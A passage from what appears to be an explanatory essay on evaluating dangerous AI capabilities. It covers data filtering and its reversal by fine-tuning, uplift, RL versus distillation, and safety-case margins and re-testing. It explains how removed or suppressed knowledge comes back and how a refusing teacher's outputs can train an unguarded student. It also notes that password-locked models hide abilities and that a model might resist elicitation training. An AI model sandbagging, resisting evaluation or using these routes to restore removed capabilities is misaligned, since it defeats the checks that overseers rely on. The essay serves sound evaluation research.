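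The answer can also change over time. If a system saves the polygon program, a much weaker model that could never have written it could run it the next day with different limits. The ability began in one model's weights and is now in the system's files, so testing the weaker model alone would not reveal it.

### Removing knowledge before training

Password-locked models can't show what happens when an ability is truly absent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied that case using knowledge related to biological weapons.

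They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, but some learned from filtered text. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training set and 9.4% in a smaller set used at the end. The weak filter was just as strict on the main set but removed only 5.0% of the final one. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

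The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In one version, the model sees all four options together, and the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model sees each option separately, and the one it rates most probable counts as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

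| Training text | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general ability hardly changed. Their higher scores with the options shown may partly reflect test-taking tricks, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. To check whether the filtered models had less practice with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 more of them, with the sensitive biology removed. Both improved by about two points and the gap remained, so the filtered models probably did lack the knowledge.

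### Absent knowledge and suppressed knowledge

The researchers also used circuit-breaking to suppress the unfiltered model's knowledge. The suppressed and filtered models scored similarly on the ordinary test. The suppressed models did slightly worse when the answer options were shown, and the filtered models did slightly worse when the options were hidden.

The suppressed and filtered models responded differently to more training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the missing subject. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, which led the project, the suppressed model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end.

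Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles gave even clearer evidence, because it undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models learned none of the missing biology from these articles, so the suppressed model probably didn't either. Its knowledge was already there in latent form, even though it scored nearly the same as the filtered models before this training.

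The 305 million tokens of training that the filtered models resisted are only about 0.06% of what they saw in their original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, and that anyone able to start such training could easily continue it. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP question sets and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is also unclear how much of the filtered models' improvement was real knowledge. Training them on deliberately false versions of the papers often raised their scores too, perhaps because the text helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

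Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make missing knowledge harder to restore by filtering the training text and also training the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They tested this on medical knowledge in a model with 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning that model to match an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

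### Giving the knowledge back as a document

All of these results concern the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also used another model to help write 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The models saw only the question in the closed-book test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book test.

EleutherAI reports that the filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included a relevant paragraph. The filter had screened more than 400 million documents to keep the tested knowledge out of the weights. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered models blocked the open-book answers, but no defence EleutherAI tried withstood further training combined with open-book prompts.

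The open-book test, like Krohn-Grimberghe's test with the formula page, is a best case for retrieval, and each question needs only one fact. In a real project, the system would have to find many papers and combine their contents, and some practical knowledge isn't written down anywhere. The experiment shows that a document can replace a missing fact, but tests on small models that were never good at biology can't show whether a library can replace years of training in a subject.

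*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of research on how models work internally, also notes that filtering is limited because a model trained without a dangerous capability may still get it from online search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this by keeping the knowledge out of its model and giving trusted users a database that supplies it. The other option, from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), is to train the removed material back into a separate version for those users, which would be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. The database seems easier to control, since the company can withdraw access at any time.

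### Could the person have searched without the model?

Despite their open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model is likely to add little if a search tool can find the dangerous information, because a person could use the same tool directly.

This reply relies on *counterfactual uplift*, which is what a person can do with the system beyond what the same person could do with the other means available:

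uplift = chance of success with the system − chance of success with the best other means

These invented figures show why the comparison matters.

| What the person has | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Only their own knowledge | 5% |
| A search engine | 40% |
| A filtered model without search | 6% |
| A filtered model with search | 55% |

The system raises this person's chance of success by 15 points compared with using the search engine they already have. Measured against a person with no help, the gain is 50 points, which makes the system look very dangerous. An evaluator who tested the model without search would have seen a gain of one point and missed nearly all of the 15-point uplift.

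The reply is convincing for the open-book test itself. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. Such a person would hardly need a model, so the filtered models' high scores are very weak evidence of uplift.

When documents are hard to use, a model can help even if every fact comes from the search. A person may not know what to search for, or may find the right paper and not understand it. They may need a month to read 500 papers that a system can go through in an hour. To measure how much the model helps, researchers would have to give some people the system and others only the search tools, then compare their results on the same task.

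The result also depends on what counts as "other means". Suppose ten companies release equally capable models. No single model provides uplift while the other nine are available, so each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference, even though the ten together might make a large one. To assess the total risk, an evaluator should also compare what people can do with the system to what they could do if none of these models existed.

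### Specialist models

A person can't always directly use a tool that a model can use. Protein language models, for example, learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict how proteins behave and to design new ones. An expert may already know how to run one, but a beginner may not know what to enter or how to read the output. If a general model can do both, it could help the beginner far more than the expert, though the ability to design proteins would still be in the specialist model's weights.

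A specialist model also differs from a calculator because its outputs are predictions, and somebody has to judge which ones to trust. A general model that does this well contributes something of its own. But it couldn't replace the specialist by writing a short program, as it did with the polygons, because the specialist's ability comes from training on a very large set of biological data.

Filtering the general model's training data does not remove knowledge from the specialist model, so some developers filter the specialist's data too. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left certain viral data out of their training sets. It also cites evidence that training Evo 2 on the missing data can improve some of the abilities the developers wanted to prevent. *The Limits of Data Filtering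 in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), similarly calls filtering a useful first step but not a complete defence. Even if the general and specialist models each passed their own tests, nobody would yet have tested the two together.

### Access to act

A text-only model can write a correct request for another blood test, but a person has to send it. If a hospital connects the same model to its ordering system, the model can send the request itself. Its weights haven't changed, and fine-tuning could not have given it this access.

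Actions also bring back new information. Lin and Xu treat the outside world as another kind of oracle, because a text-only model would have to guess what a command or an experiment would return. A system that orders 100 blood tests gets 100 results that weren't in any document.

A person who directs every step could often take the same actions themselves, so the system mainly saves them time. When no one directs the system, the evaluator has to compare it with the same system without its permissions, because there is no person with a search engine to serve as the baseline.

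## Does fine-tuning surface abilities or teach them?

Fine-tuning can change what a model can work out, though it can't give the model permission to do something like order a blood test. Unlike providing a tool or a document, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so after training it is hard to tell whether an ability is new or was already there. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which is more common, mostly in the case of reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning in maths and programming.

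Li and Liu argue that whether fine-tuning surfaces abilities or teaches them depends on where the training answers come from. In imitation, they may come from a stronger model, while in the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program marks them. The names of the methods don't settle the question, though imitation sounds like copying, and reinforcement learning sounds like discovery because it produced programs that taught themselves to play Go better than any human.

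A written solution can give a student model far more information than a pass-or-fail mark. If the student gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 80%, the solution carries about 320 bits that the student couldn't predict, although some of them only reflect the writer's choice of words (the part that EDL tries to subtract). A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit. If the student succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the mark carries only about 0.01 bits on average, because it is nearly always a fail.

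Imitation doesn't always bring in this much from outside. When a model imitates the best of its own answers, as some of the password-locked models did, the only outside input is the choice of which answers to keep. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing reinforcement learning with imitation of ordinary examples, since reinforcement learning may do better only because it had a way to pick out rare successes.

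### How a reward changes the odds

Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The best possible compromise between reward and penalty has an exact formula:

q*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and q*(y) is its probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the starting model.

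Suppose the right answer for the kidney patient gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. Training then multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2. If the model was right once in a thousand attempts before training, its odds rise from 1:999 to 148:999, which means it is right about 13% of the time. When β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the model is right about 96% of the time.

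| Chance of the right answer before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 23% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula only reweights what the model could already write, even though a rise from 0.1% to 96% would look like a new ability on any benchmark. The last row stays at zero because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

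Wu and colleagues prove the same thing for right-or-wrong rewards, and this result is the mathematical basis of their "invisible leash". In the ideal case, training changes neither the set of possible answers nor the proportions among the correct ones. If the model found one route to a solution ten times as often as another before training, it still does afterwards.

The theorem is a weaker limit in practice than it sounds. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the last row of the table never strictly applies to a language model. ProRL, a method for unusually long training that Mingjie Liu and colleagues published in 2025, also moves the starting point by periodically replacing the reference model with a newer version. With β at 0.2, three ideal rounds of this would each multiply the odds by 148, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 77%. Some methods drop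 the penalty altogether.

### When every attempt fails

In practice, sampling is a tighter limit than the formula, because a program can only reward an answer that the model writes. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to each question, perhaps 16. It then weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If one answer in 16 is right, its weight is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

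If all 16 answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and every weight is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. For G independent answers with a success rate of p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

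If a model answers a question correctly 1 time in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct is 1.6%. If its success rate is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. Training therefore helps least on the questions the model least often answers correctly.

### Starting models that catch up

If reinforcement learning only changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, the starting model should match the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points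 more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, the single-attempt score on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

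They also make a stronger claim, with weaker evidence, that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the starting models. The starting model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two competition problems.

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts at each in their main comparison. They retested ProRL's models, and four of the researchers had worked on ProRL, so they were unlikely to be biased against it. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL and its starting model both solved 2,388. ProRL alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved the other 793. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight of their main model comparisons, sometimes narrowly. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

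The reweighting formula doesn't predict these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting can't lower pass@k for any number of attempts, but their proof treats each question separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all questions at once, from a limited number of samples, so making one kind of answer common can make another rare. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model went from 4% to 40%. If a developer releases both versions, an evaluator who tests only the trained one could underestimate what an attacker can do with many attempts.

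Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the starting model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. The problems had counted as unsolved because the model failed them in a single attempt, always picking its most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, it already got them right 23.5% of the time. This is good evidence that training surfaced an existing ability on those problems, but it is little evidence about problems that the model almost never solves.

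They also used a sparse autoencoder to examine what changed inside another small model. This network breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. The features that grew most during training responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical notation. The reward required the answer to appear inside a special marker, and the model's score under this rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the marker and checked only the number, the score rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the apparent improvement was in how the model presented its answers. Boosting the same features in the model before reinforcement learning raised its score under the marker rule to 19.2%.

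Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, the score that ignored presentation had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues consider a modest gain in reasoning. Putting solved examples in the prompt also helped separate the two effects. On GSM8K, examples raised the starting model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, which reached 61.4%.

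### Problems the starting model couldn't solve

ProRL's developers had reported that long training expands what a model can do, particularly on puzzles where the starting model does badly. In the retest, some of the original advantage came from formatting. The starting model often wrote a fraction in the wrong notation or left out the spaces between digits, so the marking program rejected its answer. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and had learned the expected format. After Wu and colleagues corrected for this, the starting model caught up on many of the puzzles, though ProRL kept a lead on three kinds. The figures below show the percentage of puzzles solved at least once for two of those kinds. The first involves colouring 20 points so that no two linked points match, and the second, Boxnet, is a planning puzzle.

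| Attempts at each puzzle | Colouring, starting model | Colouring, ProRL | Boxnet, starting model | Boxnet, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 24.7 | 100 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| 1,024 | 40.6 | 100 | 25.3 | 36.6 |
| 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 | 30.8 | 44.3 |
| 16,384 | Not tested | Not tested | 34.5 | 49.2 |

Fine-tuning probably surfaced an existing ability in the colouring task, since the starting model had nearly caught up by 4,096 attempts. Boxnet is better evidence of teaching, because the trained model's lead stayed between about 11 and 15 percentage points from 16 attempts to 16,384. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could already do the individual steps of such puzzles but rarely got them all right together, and that training made it do so reliably.

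The strongest evidence for teaching comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted a task that no model could have seen, so they invented a new programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A program can read and remove the colour at the front or paint a new one at the end, and it must accept only the robots that meet the puzzle's rule. In one family of puzzles, the tape must contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The prompt explained what the commands meant, so the model only had to learn how to use them.

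Qwen3-4B, a small open model, failed all 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300 with 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Each training step included 768 attempts, so a success rate near 1 in 4,300 would have produced a success every five or six steps. The true rate was probably much lower.

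Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for about 100 steps, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed, and afterwards rewarded only complete solutions. For roughly 450 more steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its score suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call *grokking*. If the run had been stopped after 400 steps, the training would have appeared not to work.

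For practical purposes, partial credit taught the model a new ability rather than just helping it find one it already had. No realistic number of attempts had produced the ability before, and the trained model needed no help to use it. In Li and Liu's terms, this is a barrier-crossing case, because the test cases gave the model a path through steps it would almost never have completed by chance. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, however, the model's partial-credit score rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved one.

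To test how far such learning carries over, the researchers trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practised skills such as handling moving boxes and gravity in separate exercises. Its success rates on problems that combined some of these skills in ways it hadn't practised then rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a new kind of idea, such as recognising the special starting positions that make a ball repeat its path for ever.

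Cai and colleagues gave five models 256 attempts at each of a large set of maths problems. They picked out problems that were barely solvable or just out of reach, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 to 43 of them. They trained each model on these solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

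In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these. Chance explains some of this, because a model with a 0.5% success rate will fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time. But chance would also produce cases where the starting model solved a problem and the trained model failed it. The totals imply only 38 of those, so most of the improvement is real.

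It is less certain whether this was teaching. After 256 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and at that rate a few thousand attempts would very likely include a success. Some of the starting scores also look suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, while Wu and colleagues measured about 94% for an older and slightly smaller DeepSeek model. Perhaps the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were cut off, or the marking program didn't recognise them. If so, the teacher's solutions may have helped partly by showing the models how to lay out an answer. But reinforcement learning alone could also have fixed this, and it helped less, so layout probably isn't the whole explanation.

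### Why the results differ

Outside guidance seems to matter most. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on the same puzzles with and without partial credit, and it succeeded only with partial credit. The help also has to suit the task. When they replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles, matching colour patterns led to near-complete success, but treating the colours as binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of practice were about equally hard.

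The answer also depends on how new the task is to the model. Pretraining data contains a lot of school and competition maths, so a model may already have most of the methods it needs there. Questions that only the trained model could solve made up 0.7% of the second ProRL model's successes in maths and 3.6% outside maths. Much of the evidence that fine-tuning surfaces abilities comes from maths, while the clearest evidence that it teaches them comes from a programming language that didn't exist when the model was trained.

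Long training helps only if the model still has something to learn from. It was essential in Manufactoria, but in a run that Wu and colleagues followed, more training made the model worse. After 30 steps on maths problems, the model could solve 13 benchmark questions that it couldn't solve before training, but could no longer solve 22 others, given 256 attempts at each. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 questions and lost 61.

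Some of the disagreement is just about when to call an ability absent. On the colouring puzzles, a study would have reported a large new ability if it had stopped at 128 attempts, but mostly a gain in reliability if it had continued to 4,096.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward mostly surfaces existing abilities on familiar problems, but can teach new ones when something helps the model achieve its first successes. The largest model in these studies had 32 billion parameters. Leading developers train larger models for longer and on more varied tasks, so their training may teach more new abilities than the training in these experiments did. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would give a model abilities beyond those it started with.

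### Learning from a stronger model

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is the clearest case of fine-tuning that adds capability, because we can see where the new information comes from. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The distilled version stayed well ahead at every number of attempts they tried, whereas the starting model caught up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning when given enough attempts.

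A comparison by Wu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the same Qwen model on the same maths problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, with one attempt per problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and the imitating model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitating model reached 66.9%, the starting model 63.2%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55.2%. An evaluator who looked only at single attempts would have misjudged which model was more capable.

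A student model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 may improve partly because it learns from the teacher's long solutions to write more steps, which can bring out an ability it already had. To find out how much of the gain is new, researchers could train another copy of the original student on a few long solutions chosen from its own best attempts. Anything the distilled model can do that this copy can't is more likely to have come from the teacher.

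This makes it harder to evaluate open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. An evaluator who samples such a model thousands of times and fine-tunes it on its own successes learns only what can be brought out of the existing weights. Someone else can later train it on the outputs of a stronger model. How much it improves depends on the teacher model, the amount of data and how much a model of that size can absorb. The best available teacher will probably improve every few months, and the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

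Distillation matters more when the attacker can't just ask the teacher to do the dangerous task, either because the teacher refuses or because its owner monitors requests and can close the account. A teacher that refuses to write malware may still produce thousands of good examples of debugging and long-term planning, and a student with no safeguards could apply those skills to malware. Evaluators of an open-weight model should therefore fine-tune it on outputs from the strongest teacher an attacker could use. They should also report which teacher they used and when, because the result may not hold once a better teacher is available.

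## When can tests of the model alone bound the risk of the system?

An evaluator can fine-tune an open-weight model on the outputs of today's best teacher model and test it with today's scaffolds, tools and databases, but can't do this with ones that don't exist yet. So if a company wants to release a model because it failed a dangerous task, it needs some reason to think that the systems people later build around the model will fail too, and sometimes there is a good one.

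### What a bound requires

Let S(M, a) stand for the score that model M gets on the dangerous task with augmentation a. An augmentation here can be a whole combination, such as a scaffold with two tools and some fine-tuning. Tests bound the risk if, for every augmentation a that someone could use while the model is available, the evaluator has tested some augmentation t such that

S(M, a) ≤ S(M, t) + m

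where m is the safety margin. If every tested augmentation scores below T − m, where T is the danger threshold, then no system that people build from the model will reach T. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 20 points, for example, the best test result has to be below 30%.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess exactly what people will build. A test that gives the model a complete set of medical formulas covers everyone who has only some of them. But a test that gives the model no help meets the condition only if nothing anyone adds could raise the score by more than m, which is rarely true.

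Other models count as augmentations too. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself.

The score must also measure the right thing, since it comes from a stand-in task. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question set about developing biological weapons, where a score of 50% would cause concern. A low score limits the real risk only if a model that can't answer the questions also can't help develop a weapon. This problem is separate from augmentation, and the rest of this section assumes that the stand-in is a good one.

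### Matching the attacker

Tests of the model alone can bound the risk from latent capability when the evaluator has at least as much skill, time and computing power as an attacker, which is demanding but achievable. The attacker needs nothing else to bring the ability out, so such an evaluator will probably find whatever the attacker would find.

Clymer and colleagues describe an inability argument, which aims to show that an AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A *red team*, a group of testers who play the attacker, lists ways to cause the catastrophe and designs stand-in tasks for them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on those tasks and checks that it still fails. The developer also has to show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people it represents, which means working out who those people might be, what resources they have and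 how motivated they are.

A hundred full-time testers have far more working hours than a lone terrorist, and probably more skill. If someone publishes a better scaffold, the testers can read about it as soon as the terrorist can. They may also have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But they can't match everyone who might work on an open-weight model over the next few years.

Testers need to match an attacker in more than one respect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that attackers differ widely in their skill at eliciting abilities, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. A red team of excellent chemists with a small computing budget could miss something that a less expert group with more computing power would find.

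How well a model performs depends heavily on its computing budget. When AISI measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable over time. It acknowledges that this cap understates what the models can do. In other tests, AISI allowed 50 million tokens and gave the models a way to condense their earlier work so that they could keep going. Both older and newer models did substantially better with the larger budgets.

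*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an article in The Decoder, reports on a later AISI study in which agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. One cybersecurity task takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million, a twelfth of that, would have recorded a failure on a task that an attacker could complete by using more tokens.

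Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says evaluators should look for the performance that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. It leaves open how much effort is appropriate, since some further improvement is always possible. Working harder than the attacker would be safer, but the paper suggests that this is probably too cautious and not a good use of effort. That seems reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers. It's less convincing for one whose weights are public, because attackers can keep working on it long after the evaluator has finished.

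Clymer and colleagues also rely heavily on fine-tuning. They call training on human demonstrations the "gold standard", and if a model still fails at a task afterwards, they consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task. But they list ways this could go wrong. The model might be able to do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show, the examples might be too few or too similar, or the training itself might fail. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training.

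In later experiments on password-locked versions of Mistral, prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, which suggests that these exceptions matter. Trying several methods and keeping the highest score is safer.

### When the missing piece comes from outside

More skilled or thorough testing can't solve the problem of added capability. Even the best red team can't test a model with a protein-design tool that nobody has built yet. Once someone builds it, systems that use the model can do more, even though the model's weights haven't changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that deployments can acquire new tools or responsibilities after an evaluation and make its findings incomplete.

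Suppose a dangerous task has three steps. An attacker gets one attempt at each and must succeed at all three, and success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. With either of two models, the attacker has a 5% chance of success at the middle step. Then someone releases a tool that raises that chance to 90%.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole task | Whole task with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
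| Model A | 90% | 5% | 80% | 3.6% | 64.8% |
| Model B | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Multiplying the figures for each step gives the figure for the whole task. For Model A, this is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.036 without the tool and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 with it.

If the danger threshold is 25% and the margin is 20 points, a model passes when it scores below 5%. Both models pass before the tool exists. The tool makes each model 18 times as likely to succeed, which takes Model A far past the threshold and leaves Model B well below it. The margin was large enough for Model B but much too small for Model A, because Model A was good at everything except the step the tool fixed.

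A test of the whole task gives little warning of this, because scores of 3.6% and 0.2% are both low and hard to tell apart in practice. In 50 attempts, Model A has about a one in six chance of never succeeding, which is also the most likely result for Model B. A test of the first step alone would separate them easily, since Model A would succeed about 45 times out of 50 and Model B about 10.

The table also shows why a low score for a complete system can be ambiguous. Model A without the tool and Model B with it both score 3.6%, but adding the tool would make Model A dangerous, while Model B nearly always fails even with the tool.

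Testing the steps separately can also cover some tools that nobody has built. The evaluator can ask a human expert to do the middle step, give the model the correct result, and see whether it completes the rest. Model A would succeed 72% of the time and Model B 4%. No tool for the middle step could raise the success rates above those figures. Repeating this for other steps shows how much help each model needs. Model B would reach only 20% even with perfect help on two of its three steps, so it would stay under the threshold unless it had help with all three.

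But the multiplication can also be badly wrong. Suppose Model A can tell when it has failed at the middle step and can try again, up to ten times. Its chance of getting through that step rises to about 40%, and its chance of completing the task rises to 29%, which is over the threshold with no new tool. A model might also find a route that avoids the hard step. The multiplication can also overestimate the chance of success, because a model that does each step well in isolation may lose track of its plan when it does them in sequence.

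Only a test of the whole system will catch these problems. It will also show whether the model can use the tool at all. The models that Cheng and colleagues studied, for example, almost never called Python until they had been trained to. Tests of single steps show how close a model is to being dangerous and what would make it so, while tests of whole systems show what it can do with the parts that exist today. If a tool performs most of the task, the evaluator also has to check how much more people can do with the model than with the tool alone.

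### How large should the margin be?

Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that a model is far from having the dangerous ability. They suggest testing it on component tasks and on easier versions of the full task, then measuring the margin as the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the model can do and the full task. This would work better for the three-step task than a margin in percentage points, because Model A can do two of the three components and so has very little margin, even though it nearly always fails the full task.

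A margin based on past improvements is harder to defend because those improvements vary widely. METR's additions to GPT-4 in 2024 raised its score by eight points, while one page of formulas raised GLM-4.7's score by almost 50. A margin based on the first result would have been far too small for the second.

Some evidence suggests that improving the scaffold alone eventually stops producing gains. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) studies repeated improvements to the scaffold around fixed weights. For one model, further training on its own records of the tasks gave about the same small gain as the improved scaffold, and combining the two added nothing more. But this ceiling applies to scaffolds that use existing parts, and adding a new tool or a stronger partner model might raise performance above it.

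Developers haven't explained their margins in much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, gave one company a score of 25% for describing how it allows for improvements after training. The company's policy mentions a "safety buffer", and the review asks which enhancements and forecasts the buffer is based on. It adds that the buffer may need to be larger for reasoning models, because users can often improve results just by letting these models compute for longer.

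Evaluators could put a number on this by testing with much more computing power than an attacker can afford today. AISI thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast where abilities are heading. If a model succeeds at a task with 50 million tokens and the likely attacker can pay for only 2.5 million, a twentyfold fall in price would be enough to make the task affordable. Such tests can forecast cheaper use of abilities the system already has, but they can't forecast a new source of information, such as a database that doesn't exist yet.

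### Testing again

A red team can reproduce what people are able to do with a model this month, but not what the entire research community could do with several years of work. Over a short enough period, the available tools, scaffolds and training methods hardly change, so an evaluator can treat the deployment as fixed and test the model with the best of them. The resulting bound has to hold only until the next test.

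Clymer and colleagues propose safety cases that each cover a *deployment window*, the period during which the system will operate. Extending the window requires a new assessment. They also want outside auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval if it doesn't.

Re-testing makes it easier to choose a margin, because the margin has to cover only the improvement that happens between tests and while the company responds to a result. Suppose the best score on a dangerous task rises by three points a month as people publish better methods. If the company tests every three months and needs another month to act on a bad result, the margin has to be at least 12 points. With yearly tests, it would have to be at least 39.

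That calculation assumes steady progress, and the tool in the three-step example would invalidate it in a day. So the company also needs to re-test whenever a relevant tool appears. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for keeping records of safety evidence, would help. It gives each piece of evidence an exact system configuration, an expiry date and a list of dependencies. When a dependency changes, the evidence that relied on it lapses and the rest can remain valid. For Model A, the list would have to include the fact that no available tool does the middle step.

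Re-testing is useful only if the company can act on the result. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a developer that plans to monitor progress in scaffolding has to keep the weights secure so that it can withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous. Once the weights are public or stolen, a later test can show that the bound has failed but can't restore it. The original test of an open-weight model therefore has to cover every augmentation people will develop while the model is in use. Model B might meet that standard for a few years, but Model A wouldn't.

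### Scaffolds change behaviour as well as ability

If no available system can do a dangerous task, it doesn't matter how any of them is inclined to behave. But many models are capable enough to cause harm. Their safety depends partly on behaviour that companies rely on, such as refusing harmful requests or warning users about mistakes, and a scaffold can make that behaviour more or less likely.

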